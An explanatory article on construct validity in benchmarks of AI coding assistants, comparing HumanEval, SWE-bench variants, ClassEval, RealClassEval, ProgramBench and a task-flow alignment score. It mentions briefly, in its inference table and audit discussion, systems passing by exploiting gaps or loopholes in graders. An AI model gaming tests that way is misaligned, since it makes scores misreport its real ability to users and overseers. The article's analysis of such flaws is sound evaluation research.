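# Threats to validity in benchmarks of AI coding assistants: synthetic tasks, single-language scope and construct validity

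## What does a coding benchmark measure, and when is its score valid?

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with an automatic procedure for grading the answers. Researchers give each task to an AI system and report the share it got right. The system may be a language model alone, which takes in text and returns text, or a coding agent such as Claude Code. In a coding agent, the model works inside a scaffold, which is software that lets it read files, run commands and try again after a failure.

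Companies choose between coding assistants partly by their benchmark scores, and OpenAI also uses such scores to decide what safeguards a model needs. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it called the model its best for software engineering and quoted a customer, the trading firm Jane Street, on how well Astra did on the firm's own coding benchmarks. These uses assume that success on a limited set of prepared tasks carries over to work outside the benchmark.

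### A task from HumanEval

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 small, handwritten Python problems, to test Codex, a model that OpenAI had trained on public code. In one problem, `incr_list`, the model receives a function signature, which gives the function's name and its input (a list), and a docstring, a short description placed under the signature. The docstring asks for the same list with every element increased by 1 and gives examples, such as `[1, 2, 3]` becoming `[2, 3, 4]`. The model has to write the body of the function. Codex wrote `return [i + 1 for i in l]`, which is correct.

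A program, rather than a person, grades that line by running the function on prepared inputs and comparing the outputs with the expected ones. Programmers call such checks unit tests, and HumanEval has an average of 7.7 per problem. One test might call `incr_list` with an empty list and check that it returns an empty list. If every test passes, the problem counts as solved.

Before HumanEval, researchers mostly graded generated code by comparing its text with a reference solution. This works badly because many different programs can do the same job. Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often scored higher than right ones on BLEU, a standard measure of textual overlap. Running the code removes this problem but creates another, because a program then counts as correct if it passes the cases the test writer thought of.

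HumanEval consists of synthetic tasks, meaning tasks invented for the benchmark rather than taken from a real software project. Chen and colleagues invented them because they had trained Codex on code from 54 million GitHub repositories, and GitHub already holds solutions to many published exercises. A model that has seen a solution in training can repeat it without solving the problem. The presence of benchmark tasks or their solutions in the training data is called contamination. New problems guard against it only until they are published.

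### Pass@k

A language model gives different answers on different attempts, so "did it solve the problem?" has no single answer. Chen and colleagues reported pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes all the tests. One could generate exactly k attempts and look, but the result would jump about from run to run. They generated a larger number n instead (200 in their case), counted the number c that passed, and computed

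pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

for each problem, then averaged over problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n. C(n−c, k) is the number of picks that contain nothing but failures. The fraction is therefore the chance that a random pick of k attempts includes no success.

Suppose a model makes 10 attempts at a problem and 3 pass. For k = 1, the formula gives 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. For k = 5, there are 252 ways to pick 5 attempts, and 21 of them contain only failures, so the formula gives 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The simpler estimate 1 − (1 − 0.3)^5 gives about 0.83, but Chen and colleagues show that this estimate is too low on average.

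The same model can score 0.30 or 0.92 on the same problem, depending on k. The higher score applies only to someone who can pick a correct solution out of five attempts, which in a benchmark requires having the tests. Chen and colleagues measured how much this matters using a version of Codex that they had trained further on correct standalone functions. It solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt. With 100 attempts, it solved 44.5% when they chose the one to which the model had assigned the highest average probability, and 77.5% when they used the tests to choose. A developer who sees one suggestion in an editor is much closer to the first two situations than to the third.

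Pass rates also vary widely between problems, which the average doesn't show. Codex passed `incr_list` on about 90% of single attempts, but passed a problem about decoding a scrambled string on only about 0.5%. The same model would have scored very differently on a different mix of problems.

### A task from SWE-bench

HumanEval's problems are self-contained and can be solved in a few lines of code. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *SWE-bench* that most software work is different, since fixing a bug may require searching a large repository and changing functions in several files. They therefore took their tasks from GitHub issues and pull requests. Users open issues to report bugs or request features, and developers open pull requests to propose changes, which the project's maintainers merge if they accept them.

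Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They selected merged requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests on the code before and after the change, and kept only the requests in which at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 requests, about one in forty. Tasks like these, which come from the history of a real repository, are mined tasks.

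One SWE-bench task, which OpenAI reproduced in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), comes from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. A user had reported that `kernS`, a function that turns text into a mathematical expression, crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The issue consists of a title, a few lines of code that trigger the crash, and the error message. The system under test receives this text and the whole repository as it stood before the fix, but not the tests or the gold patch (the reference change, in this case the one SymPy's developers merged). Across SWE-bench, the average repository has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code, and the average gold patch touches 33 lines, so finding where to make the change is a large part of the task.

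When the system has finished editing, the grader runs two kinds of hidden tests. Fail-to-pass tests check the repair. For `kernS`, the test calls the function on the reported input, which crashes the old code, and checks that the result equals 2x/(x−1). Regression tests check that behaviour that worked before still works; a typical SWE-bench task has about 50 of them. The system resolves a task only if every test passes. Its resolve rate is the share of tasks it resolves, which is the same measure as pass@1. In 2023, the best model that Jimenez and colleagues tried, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of tasks.

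### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

By August 2024 the best agents resolved 20% of SWE-bench, and OpenAI suspected that some of the remaining failures were caused by flaws in the tasks. A grader can fail a correct solution (a false rejection) or pass a wrong or incomplete one (a false acceptance), and OpenAI was mainly worried about false rejections. Working with the creators of SWE-bench, it hired 93 developers experienced in Python to review 1,699 randomly chosen problems. Three developers separately rated each problem from 0 to 3 on how unclear the issue text left the task and on the extent to which the tests would fail valid solutions. OpenAI took the harshest of the three ratings on each question and removed any problem that scored 2 or more on either, or that had another serious flaw.

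This strict rule removed 68.3% of the problems. OpenAI assembled the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest, keeping as many as it could of those that would take a developer more than an hour, but there were only 45 of these. The reviewers estimated that 196 of the 500 would take less than 15 minutes.

The same GPT-4o model, with the best open-source scaffold, scored 16% on SWE-bench and 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. To check whether the new set was simply easier, OpenAI grouped tasks by estimated difficulty. Success also rose within the groups, which is better explained by the removal of impossible tasks than by a mere shift towards easy ones.

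*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) criticises Verified on two grounds: 161 of its 500 tasks need a change of only one or two lines, and its code is public, so models have probably trained on it. The new benchmark excludes changes of ten lines or fewer. Some of its code is under copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes software built on the code to share it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expect this to deter companies from using the code as training data. They also bought 18 private repositories from startups. The benchmark has a public set of 731 tasks, a commercial set of 276 from the startups, and a held-out set of 858 for checking later whether developers have tuned their models to the public one.

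In their tests, the best model on the public set resolved 43.6% of tasks, and the best on the commercial set resolved 17.8%. They attribute the gap to the difficulty of enterprise code. The same pattern would appear if no model had seen the commercial code in training, and we can't distinguish the two explanations from these percentages alone.

SWE-Bench Pro also gives the system more help. People rewrote each issue, added a list of requirements and, where the tests call a function or class by name, supplied the name. This protects correct solutions from being wrongly rejected. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that it also changes what the benchmark measures, because a system given detailed requirements has to implement them but no longer has to work out what an unclear request means.

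| Benchmark | Year | Tasks | Source of the tasks | Languages | Size of the reference solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 2021 | 164 | Written by hand | Python | Usually a few lines |
| SWE-bench | 2023 | 2,294 | 12 public repositories | Python | 33 lines in 1.7 files on average |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2024 | 500 | Screened subset of SWE-bench | Python | One or two lines in 161 tasks |
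| SWE-Bench Pro | 2025 | 1,865 | 41 repositories, 18 of them private | Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript in the public set | 107 lines in 4.1 files on average |

Scores on these benchmarks have climbed fast. The best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9% by February 2026, when OpenAI published *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. On Pro's public set, the leading models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. That paper withdrew the recommendation in July because an audit had found faulty tasks in Pro too.

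In *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*, Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026) checked in October which coding benchmarks the makers of the newest models report. They found nine across the reports for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, and SWE-Bench Pro was still among them. Some newer ones, such as DeepSWE, use authored tasks, which an engineer writes from scratch for a real repository without copying its history. Seven of the eight benchmarks whose scoring they could analyse report the share of tasks that a system passes, much as HumanEval did. Two of those seven also use written criteria that a language model applies as judge.

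### Kinds of validity

Psychologists faced this problem first, with tests of personality and intelligence. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) described a construct as an attribute that the tester proposes and assumes will affect test performance. Proneness to anxiety and software engineering capability are both constructs, and nobody can observe either directly. Construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports claims about the construct.

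Their main example shows what such claims require. Suppose scores on a questionnaire correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That coefficient is enough for anyone who only wants to predict sweating. But claiming that the questionnaire measures proneness to anxiety requires ruling out other explanations. Perhaps it measures academic ambition, and ambitious students sweat when they fail. Ruling this out takes other evidence, such as finding that the scores are unrelated to the students' career aims. Similarly, a high SWE-bench score might reflect skill at repairing software or familiarity with 12 well-known Python projects, and the score alone can't distinguish between them.

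Cronbach and Meehl distinguished construct validity from older kinds, including content validity and predictive validity. Content validity is the degree to which the tasks cover the parts of the construct. They wrote that test makers can secure it by defining the whole range of tasks they care about and sampling from it systematically. SWE-bench instead took its tasks from the existing records of 12 projects and kept those that passed its filters. Predictive validity is the degree to which a score predicts an outcome that matters, such as a maintainer merging the change. The tasks need not resemble the job. For example, an employer with no interest in how well applicants handle wooden blocks may still use a block test if it predicts who will work well.

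Four decades later, Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that these are parts of a single concept, not separate properties for a tester to choose from. His concept also includes the social consequences of using the score. Two threats from his account recur in the writing on coding benchmarks. Underrepresentation occurs when a test is too narrow and misses part of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when scores differ because of something other than the construct, as when a reading test in tiny print partly measures eyesight.

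Software engineering researchers adopted this vocabulary but have not always used it carefully. Sjøberg and Bergersen (2023), in *Improving the Reporting of Threats to Construct Validity*, examined 83 journal articles that discuss construct validity. About three-fifths of the passages concerned something else, most often internal validity, which is whether a study has found the true cause of an effect. Of the 36 articles that defined construct validity, 24 did not follow their own definition. Sjøberg and Bergersen also distinguish external validity, the degree to which a finding holds beyond the study. For a benchmark, that means other tasks, languages, projects and users.

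Which of these terms fits a given weakness depends on what the benchmark's makers claim it measures. If they claim it measures bug repair in Python projects, whether its results apply to Rust is a question of external validity. If they claim it measures coding capability, the absence of Rust is a problem of content validity, because part of the construct goes untested.

Psychologists have a century of data on which human abilities go together, so they can infer something about a person's other abilities from a good result on one kind of problem. Much of this research is still missing for language models, and Berndt and colleagues list it as work to be done. Until it is done, they would read a score as evidence only about the particular abilities that the tasks exercise. Writing code that passes tests does not establish that a system can understand requirements, design an architecture or review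 someone else's code.

### From "passed the tests" to "can do software work"

The grader records whether a change passed certain tests, but the reader wants to know whether the system can do software work. Inferring this from the test results takes several steps. Each conclusion in the table depends on the one above it.

| Conclusion | What must hold to reach it | Doubt that applies |
|---|---|---|
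| The change passed the hidden tests. | The grader observes this directly. | None |
| The change solves the problem in the issue. | The tests pass right solutions and fail wrong ones. | Scoring: false acceptance, false rejection |
| The system worked the solution out. | It did not recall the fix from training, look it up or exploit a gap in the grader. | Scoring: construct-irrelevant variance |
| The system can solve other such problems in Python projects. | The benchmark's tasks resemble those other problems. | Choice of tasks |
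| The system can solve them in other languages. | Skill in Python carries over. | Single-language scope |
| The system can do the work that developers would give it. | The tasks cover that work, and the people responsible for the code would accept what passes. | Choice of tasks; scoring |

The new test for the `kernS` repair checks only one input, so a change that returned the right answer for that string but left the fault in place would also pass. SymPy's code is public and included the developers' fix before SWE-bench existed, so a model may have been trained on that fix. The repair also involves only Python. The user who filed the issue had already reduced the fault to a short example and included the error message, which can be most of the work in ordinary debugging.

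False rejections lower a benchmark score, while false acceptances and contamination raise it. How much these errors matter depends on how the score is used. An error that affects all systems equally changes their scores but not their ranking, so the scores may still be good enough for a buyer comparing two assistants. Contamination differs from model to model, so it can change the ranking as well.

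Safety decisions depend on a model's level of capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets capability thresholds in three areas, including AI self-improvement, which is a system's ability to speed up AI research. A model reaches the "High" threshold in this area if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant would, relative to what they could do in 2024. OpenAI must then apply stricter security controls. At "Critical", the level of fully automated AI research, it must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. No test measures how much a model helps researchers in this sense directly, so OpenAI estimates this construct from indicators, many of them coding tasks. In 2024 the company used SWE-bench as one of several evaluations for an earlier version of this category, and it gave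 the risk of underestimating a model as one reason for cleaning up the benchmark.

The indicators have since changed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test built from 41 real bugs in the company's research experiments, each of which had taken up hours or days of experienced researchers' time. Astra scored 78.05%, equivalent to 32 of the 41 bugs, which OpenAI placed below its indicative threshold for High. With only 41 bugs, grading one wrongly moves the score by 2.4 percentage points.

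## Do results on synthetic tasks hold for real code?

OpenAI built its 41-bug test from faults that had delayed its own researchers, whereas the problems in HumanEval were invented for the benchmark. Critics argue that success on invented problems is weak evidence about real code. In one direct comparison, seven models passed 84–89% of the tests on synthetic Python classes and 25–34% on real ones. The two sets of tasks also differed in other ways, which may account for much of the gap.

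### Where tasks come from

Someone creating a synthetic task can write the description and the tests together, so that the tests require only what the description states, and can make sure that no solution is public yet. But synthetic tasks leave out existing code, so solving `incr_list` doesn't require following a project's conventions or keeping functions in other files working.

Mined tasks keep the existing code and start from a real need, but they rely on text and tests written for other purposes. Users write issues for maintainers who know the project and can ask questions, while developers write tests to check one particular fix. The tests may therefore require something that isn't in the issue, and OpenAI's audits found that this happens often. The fixes are also public, which creates a risk of contamination.

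An engineer who writes a new task for a real repository keeps the surrounding code and regains control of the description and the tests. No published fix exists when the benchmark comes out. But no user asked for the change, so the tasks reflect what engineers thought worth asking for and knew how to test. They also take a lot of expert time to write.

Some benchmark makers mix these approaches. In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) introduced bugs, most of them artificial, into 128 working Python repositories. They prompted a language model to plant a bug in a function or to rewrite a function from its header and docstring. They also altered code mechanically, for example by removing a loop or changing an operator, and had a model undo past pull requests. They ran each project's tests and kept every change that made at least one passing test fail. A model then read the change,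 a failing test and the error output, and wrote a bug report in the style of a GitHub issue. The whole collection of 50,137 tasks cost about $1,360 and took 20 hours of one author's time, although the money paid for only about 10,000 of the bug reports.

Another method is to delete working code and ask a model to restore it. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) describes an early example, Commit0, which removes the body of every function and class in 54 Python libraries. The model has to write them again so that the libraries' own tests pass.

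Vibe Code Bench contains no existing code. According to Berndt and colleagues, a pipeline built on GPT-5 wrote its 100 specifications for web applications, and people then reviewed them in two passes and a final audit. A browser agent grades each finished application by working through prepared sequences of actions. Human review can remove contradictions and gaps from the specifications, but they still describe applications that a model proposed, which may differ from the ones customers want.

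### ClassEval and RealClassEval

ClassEval, published in 2023, is a set of 100 synthetic tasks in which a model has to write a whole Python class, which bundles data with the functions, called methods, that work on it. *Evaluation of the Programming Skills of Large Language Models* (2024) gives examples that include a staff management system, a bank and a database of books. People wrote the tasks by hand, which took about 500 hours according to *ClassEval-Pro* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026). According to *Evaluating Software Process Models for Multi-Agent Class-Level Code Generation* (2025), the model receives a skeleton of the class with the import statements, a short description, the constructor (the method that sets up a new object) and a detailed specification of every other method. The model fills in the methods, and an average of 33 tests per class check the result.

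Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (*Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks*, 2025) built a counterpart called RealClassEval from 400 classes in open-source projects. They removed the code inside each method and kept the names, inputs and any docstrings. Half of the classes came from CodeSearchNet, a widely used collection of public code that the models had probably trained on. The other half came from repositories created after 31 March 2025, too late for any model to have trained on them.

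The seven models were GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-OSS, Codestral, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Coder. Each received only the skeleton and wrote the whole class in one go. The models could not search the repository, run their code or try again.

Rahman and colleagues scored each class by the share of its tests that passed. A class that passes nine tests out of ten scores 90%, whereas it would count as a failure on SWE-bench. The models' average scores ranged from 83.6% to 88.3% on ClassEval and from 24.6% to 33.6% on the real classes.

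The models scored almost the same on older classes, which they could have seen before, as on newer ones. Only GPT-OSS showed a significant difference, and the effect was negligible. If the models had been recalling particular projects, they should have done better on the older ones. Rahman and colleagues treat this as suggestive because CodeSearchNet stores single functions, so a model trained on it would have seen parts of a class but not the whole class. The comparison also doesn't show whether the models had memorised ClassEval, whose tasks have been public since 2023. Memorising those tasks would raise only the synthetic score.

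The kinds of failure also differed. On ClassEval, 72% of the errors were AssertionErrors, which usually mean that the code ran but gave a wrong answer. On the real classes, AssertionErrors made up only 5% of the errors for older code and 18% for newer code. Almost half of the errors on the real classes were AttributeErrors, which occur when a program tries to use a field or method that an object doesn't have, and nearly a quarter were TypeErrors, which occur when a program uses a value of the wrong kind. Each of these made up about 2% of the errors on ClassEval. There were no syntax errors on ClassEval or the real classes.

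Rahman and colleagues take these errors as a sign that models have mastered Python's grammar but struggle with object-oriented code, where many kinds of object have to work together. But a competent programmer would make the same errors if she had to guess the names of fields and methods in code she couldn't see.

One of the paper's examples shows how such guessing arises. `SubdomainMiddleware` is a class for websites that adds a `subdomain` attribute to each incoming request. In the original code, one of its methods only calls `get_domain()`, a function defined outside the class. In the skeleton, the only description of this method is that it returns the domain used to identify the subdomain. A developer with the project open would find `get_domain()` in a few seconds, but a model given only the skeleton has no information about it. The model has to get the domain another way, and its code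 may fail even if it would be reasonable in another project.

### Harder code or missing code?

Rahman and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations. They grouped the classes by coupling (how much a class relies on other classes) and compared synthetic and real classes within each group. If missing context caused the gap, the gap should have shrunk among classes with low coupling, but it was only slightly smaller there than among classes with high coupling.

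This result is weaker than it looks. A class can rely on few others and still follow conventions that are visible only in the rest of the project, such as the format of a configuration file. The measure of coupling may also be flawed, because the paper lists it as a property of the code that the models wrote. If Rahman and colleagues divided the classes by that figure, a real class would have counted as independent whenever the model failed to use the project code that the original relied on. They accept that their analysis cannot rule out an effect of missing context, since none of the real classes came with its repository, and that missing context probably explains part of the gap.

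A better test has the same model write the same classes with and without access to the repository. *Class-Level Code Generation from Natural Language Using Iterative, Tool-Enhanced Reasoning over Repository* (Deshpande, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) had already done this with an older model, GPT-4. Its benchmark, RepoClassBench, includes 97 Python classes from real projects. GPT-4 wrote a detailed description of each class from its source code, then tried to write the class from that description under several conditions. A class counted as correct only if it passed every test.

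| What GPT-4 received besides the description | Python classes that passed every test |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.2% |
| Error messages from failed tests | 8.4% |
| Similar code from the repository | 17.0% |
| Similar code, retrieved again after each attempt | 23.5% |
| Similar code, tools for looking up other code, and error messages | 29.4% |

Code from the repository alone raised the score from 1.2% to 23.5%. The gain was even larger for Java, where GPT-4 rose from 0.9% to 70.6% with the lookup tools and error messages, although it worked from less detailed descriptions. Deshpande and colleagues chose only classes that use other files in their project, so context would probably matter less for an average class. Some of the improvement came from near-copies, because repositories often contain several similar classes. Even so, a model's score on real classes can depend more on the context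 it is given than on which model it is.

Rahman and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same benchmark. They give its baseline on Python classes as 24–34%, close to their own result, and suggest that richer descriptions and more context therefore do little to help. But the actual baseline, in which GPT-4 saw only the description, was 1.2%. The scores near 30% came from attempts with access to the repository. The same three researchers describe the higher scores correctly in *OpenClassGen* (Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab, 2025), which attributes a pass rate of up to 29% to agents with full repository access.

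*OpenClassGen* provides a second measurement, in which three other models, including Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 33% on 300 real classes, so the low score wasn't limited to the first seven models or the first 400 classes. The result doesn't show why scores were low, because these models also worked from skeletons without the repository.

The tests are another possible cause. Getting hundreds of old projects running would have been impractical, so Rahman and colleagues generated tests automatically with Pynguin, which searches for inputs that reach as much of the code as possible. Its tests covered 93% of the branches (alternative paths through the code) in ClassEval's classes, but only 59% in the real ones. A branch that no test reaches can't cause a failure, so the lower coverage should, if anything, have made the real classes easier to pass.

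A poor test can also fail correct code. Pynguin generates tests without a description of what a class should do, so they can only record what the existing code does, including details that another correct version might not share. Rahman and colleagues inspected 78 of the test suites for real classes and found explicit checks in 69, but they did not establish whether those checks tested what the class was meant to do. They acknowledge in *OpenClassGen* that such tests may reject correct implementations. In one of their experiments, removing every docstring from the skeletons lowered the pass rate by at most 3.1 percentage points, which is consistent with this. Since describing what the code should do made so little difference, the failures may have more to do with missing code or the tests than with the model's understanding of the task.

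Size doesn't explain the gap. The older real classes averaged 2.5 methods and the newer ones 3.7, while ClassEval's have about 5.

Synthetic classes aren't always easy, either. Chen and colleagues built ClassEval-Pro by having a model merge recent classes that use only Python's standard library into larger ones. One task combines a database query builder with a game player's inventory. The best of five models, Qwen3-480B, passed every test on only 45.6% of these classes, although it got 84.2% of the individual methods right. Most failures came from faulty logic or from methods that didn't fit together. We can't compare the 45.6% directly with the 84–89% on ClassEval, because Rahman and colleagues gave credit for partly correct classes. But synthetic tasks can be difficult without hiding any code, so the high scores on ClassEval reflect how easy those particular tasks are for current models.

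RealClassEval therefore shows only that a high score on ClassEval didn't mean a model could rebuild real classes from their skeletons. That matters to anyone who took ClassEval as a measure of class-writing in general. Rahman and colleagues go further and advise companies to expect pass rates of 25–34% on real classes. This advice fits a tool that is given one skeleton and one attempt. Coding agents can now read the whole repository and run their code, and the leading ones resolve most of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, which also come from real projects. Contamination may have raised their scores, but the low scores on RealClassEval are not a general limit on what models can do with real code.

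### The debate over artificial faults

Software testing researchers have debated a similar question for decades. They want to know how well a set of tests finds faults, but real faults are hard to collect. For example, *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) cites an attempt to reproduce known faults in deep learning programs that succeeded for only 52% of them. Researchers therefore make small changes to a working program, such as replacing `<` with `<=`, and count how many of the altered versions, called mutants, the tests catch. SWE-smith's mechanical bugs are mutants used for a new purpose.

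A mutant is useful if it is coupled to a real fault, meaning that tests which catch the mutant tend to catch the real fault too, even if the two look different. Researchers can only find this out by comparing mutants with real faults. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) reviews several such comparisons. In an early one, researchers used mutants, real faults and hand-planted faults, and concluded that carefully selected mutants give a good indication of how well tests detect real faults.

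Later results were less favourable to using mutants to compare techniques for deciding which tests to run first. Developers use these techniques when a large project has too many tests to run at once. Patterson and colleagues compared four of them and concluded that mutants may be a poor substitute for real faults. One possible reason is that mutants are spread more evenly through a program than real faults, so they may favour a different technique. *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software* (2026) still describes the evidence as supporting mutants as a proxy for real faults, with limitations.

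A synthetic benchmark is a good substitute for real tasks if systems that do better on it also do better on real ones. The gap in average scores on RealClassEval doesn't show whether this is true, because a benchmark could overstate every score by 55 points and still rank systems correctly. Rahman and colleagues' seven models are a poor test of the ranking, since they all scored within five points of one another on ClassEval. A proper test would need many systems of widely different ability. It would also have to be repeated for each use, because a benchmark that ranks models well enough may still be misleading about how much of a company's work they can do.

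SWE-smith provides some evidence about training, its main purpose. Yang and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 1,000 tasks of each of four kinds, then trained a small model separately on each kind, using equal numbers of successful attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, the small model resolved 9.2% of tasks after training on reversed pull requests, 8.8% after training on functions that a model had rewritten and 8.6% after training on mechanical changes. With margins of error of almost two points, these three results are indistinguishable. Training on bugs that a model had planted on request was less useful, with 5.7% of tasks resolved. In a separate comparison, training with model-written bug reports worked about as well as training with the original text (7.7% against 7.8%).

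Artificial bugs can therefore teach a model about as much as reversed real changes, depending on how the bugs are made, but they may not measure a model's ability as well. Yang and colleagues checked that their tasks were about as hard as SWE-bench's, using a model they had trained to rate difficulty, but two sets of tasks can be equally hard for different reasons.

### The case for tasks made on purpose

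Benchmark makers can now use real code without giving up control, because they can choose a real repository and still write the task themselves. DeepSWE, which appears in all three model reports that Berndt and colleagues examined, has 113 such tasks in 91 active open-source repositories and five programming languages, and its tests are also handwritten.

DeepSWE has little more than one task per repository, so familiarity with any one project can affect its score far less than a SWE-bench score. Its tests check the software's visible behavior, so a solution can pass even if its internal structure differs from the reference. The tasks also call for larger code changes from comparatively short descriptions, which is closer to how people often ask for work. But the shorter the description, the more the test writer has to assume about what a reasonable reader would infer. Tests written specifically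 for a task can be matched to its description, but someone still has to check that they do match.

For each of ProgramBench's 200 tasks, Yang and colleagues compiled an open-source program and removed the source code. The agent receives the compiled program, which it can run but not read, and the user documentation. It has to write a program that behaves identically, using any language and internal design. The originals range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg.

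The agent can find out what any hidden test requires by running the same command on the original program and looking at the output. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the tests by trying out the original, with access to its source code. Yang and colleagues discarded every test that the original failed or that a dummy program passed, which left a median of 770 tests per task. In a sample of 100 programs, these tests ran an average of 80% of the lines of code, compared with 57% for the projects' own tests. Yang and colleagues also audited all 200 tasks and found no test that used an undocumented option.

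In May 2026, none of the nine models tested passed every test on any task. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks. The lack of full passes partly reflects a strict rule under which one failure among hundreds of tests fails the task. It also reflects how much work the models did. GPT-5.4 used an average of 16 calls per task and stopped long before the limit of 1,000 steps, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 used 475. Stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, have come out since, so the May results don't show what current systems can do.

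The design doesn't make every task fair in practice. Vetto, a company that builds such tasks, audited the released benchmark and found problems with duplicate tests, the quality of the environments, loopholes and fairness. Duplicate tests give a system credit several times for getting one behaviour right. After the audit, Vetto added checks by people, programs and AI agents to *ProgramBench Vetted*, its own set of 50 tasks based on the same principle. Vetto has an interest in finding faults in a rival product, but a sound principle can't prevent these faults on its own.

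The programs are also far from new, and models have very probably been trained on SQLite's source code. The task instructions, reproduced in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), tell agents to work only from what they observe, even if they recognise the program, but this can't remove what a model learned in training. Authored tasks such as DeepSWE's have the advantage here because they had no public solution when they were released.

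These benchmarks differ in where the code and the request came from, and in whether the system can find out what the tests will require. People tend to blur these two differences when they call a benchmark "realistic".

| Benchmark | Code | Request | Can the system find out what the tests demand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClassEval | Invented | Invented | Yes, from the detailed skeleton |
| SWE-bench | Real | Real | Not always |
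| RealClassEval | Real | Invented | Often not, without the repository |
| DeepSWE | Real | Invented | Intended, by testing visible behaviour |
| ProgramBench | Real, but hidden | Invented | Yes in principle, by running the program |

A benchmark maker has to establish separately that a task is realistic and that it is fair. RealClassEval uses real code but withholds information that any developer on the project would have. ProgramBench gives an agent a way to discover every behaviour that its tests check, but few developers will ever have to rebuild SQLite without its source code. A low score on an unfair task may only mean that the system lacked information, even if the code was real. A low score on a fair but artificial task does show that the system failed at something, though it may be something no developer would ask for.

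## Do the tasks match what developers ask assistants to do?

Many developers ask assistants to explain a function, plan a change or run the tests, while few will ask one to rebuild SQLite. Nearly all the benchmarks described so far require only a code change that passes tests, and most describe that change in more detail than a developer would type. This limits their content validity, whether the tasks are real or invented, because they omit much of what people use assistants for.

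### What developers ask for

JetBrains makes programming tools with a built-in coding agent, so it can record what its users ask for. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (Slinko, Golubev and Titov, 2026) analysed 4,782 sessions, each a conversation between a developer and the agent, containing about 14,000 user messages in total. A language model assigned each message to one of 16 types, such as bug fix, new feature, planning, code review or running a command. The same model then classified the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro.

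New features made up 54.7% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks and bug fixes 39.1%, or 93.8% together. Among the developers' messages, the shares were 18.9% and 25.9%, or 44.8% together. In sessions with at least three messages, 9.7% of messages were general programming questions and 6.1% asked how the project's own code worked. Developers also switched between types of request as they worked. Someone might request a feature, then ask about existing behaviour, then ask for a review.

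The labels are imperfect. When three models classified the same 100 sessions, any two of them agreed on about 76% of the messages on average, and nobody has checked the labels against human ones. But errors of that size could hardly produce a gap of 49 percentage points. A bigger problem is that counting messages is a poor way to measure work, because "Run the tests" counts as much as a request for a feature that takes the agent an hour. Bug fixes and features may therefore take up more of an assistant's time than these percentages suggest.

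Slinko and colleagues concentrated on the longer sessions, which made up only 33% of the total. Just over half of the sessions had a single message, like a SWE-Bench Pro task, so the single-message format seems more realistic than they imply. Judging by their figures, though, the longer sessions contained about 70% of all messages.

They also applied the classifier to three public collections of sessions. SpecStory, a set of sessions exported from programming tools, came closest to the JetBrains data but had more planning. In DataClaw, a set of sessions that developers chose to share, most messages were commands to run or other short instructions. Running commands and planning dominated SWE-chat, a collection of about 6,000 sessions. A benchmark built to match one of these groups would misrepresent the others.

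### Scoring the match

Slinko and colleagues propose a number for how closely a benchmark resembles a chosen group of users, the TaskFlow Alignment Score:

TFAS = 100 · (S_L · S_T · S_R)^(1/3)

S_L compares the lengths of sessions, S_T the types of request, and S_R the transitions, meaning which type follows which. Each of the three is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. If P is the users' distribution, Q the benchmark's and M the average of the two, the divergence is

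½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M).

It is 0 when P and Q are identical and 1 when they have no overlap, so each S ranges from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical).

Slinko and colleagues took 700 SWE-Bench Pro tasks and had a model split each description into three successive messages. Compared with the longer JetBrains sessions, the split tasks had S_L = 0.491, S_T = 0.740 and S_R = 0.582. The overall score is the cube root of their product, multiplied by 100, which is 59.6. Length is the lowest component because every split task has exactly three messages, while real sessions vary. The original tasks, with one message each, score 0 because the chosen target excludes sessions of fewer than three messages and a zero in any component makes the whole score zero.

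The method, SWE-TaskFlow, also inserts questions about how the repository's code works. Each has a hidden reference answer and a script that proves it can be answered from the code. Adding 454 questions to 255 of the tasks, in positions chosen to maximise the score, raised it to 77.8. S_T reached 0.815 even though SWE-TaskFlow cannot yet generate requests for planning, code review or running commands, so a benchmark can get a high alignment score while leaving out whole kinds of work.

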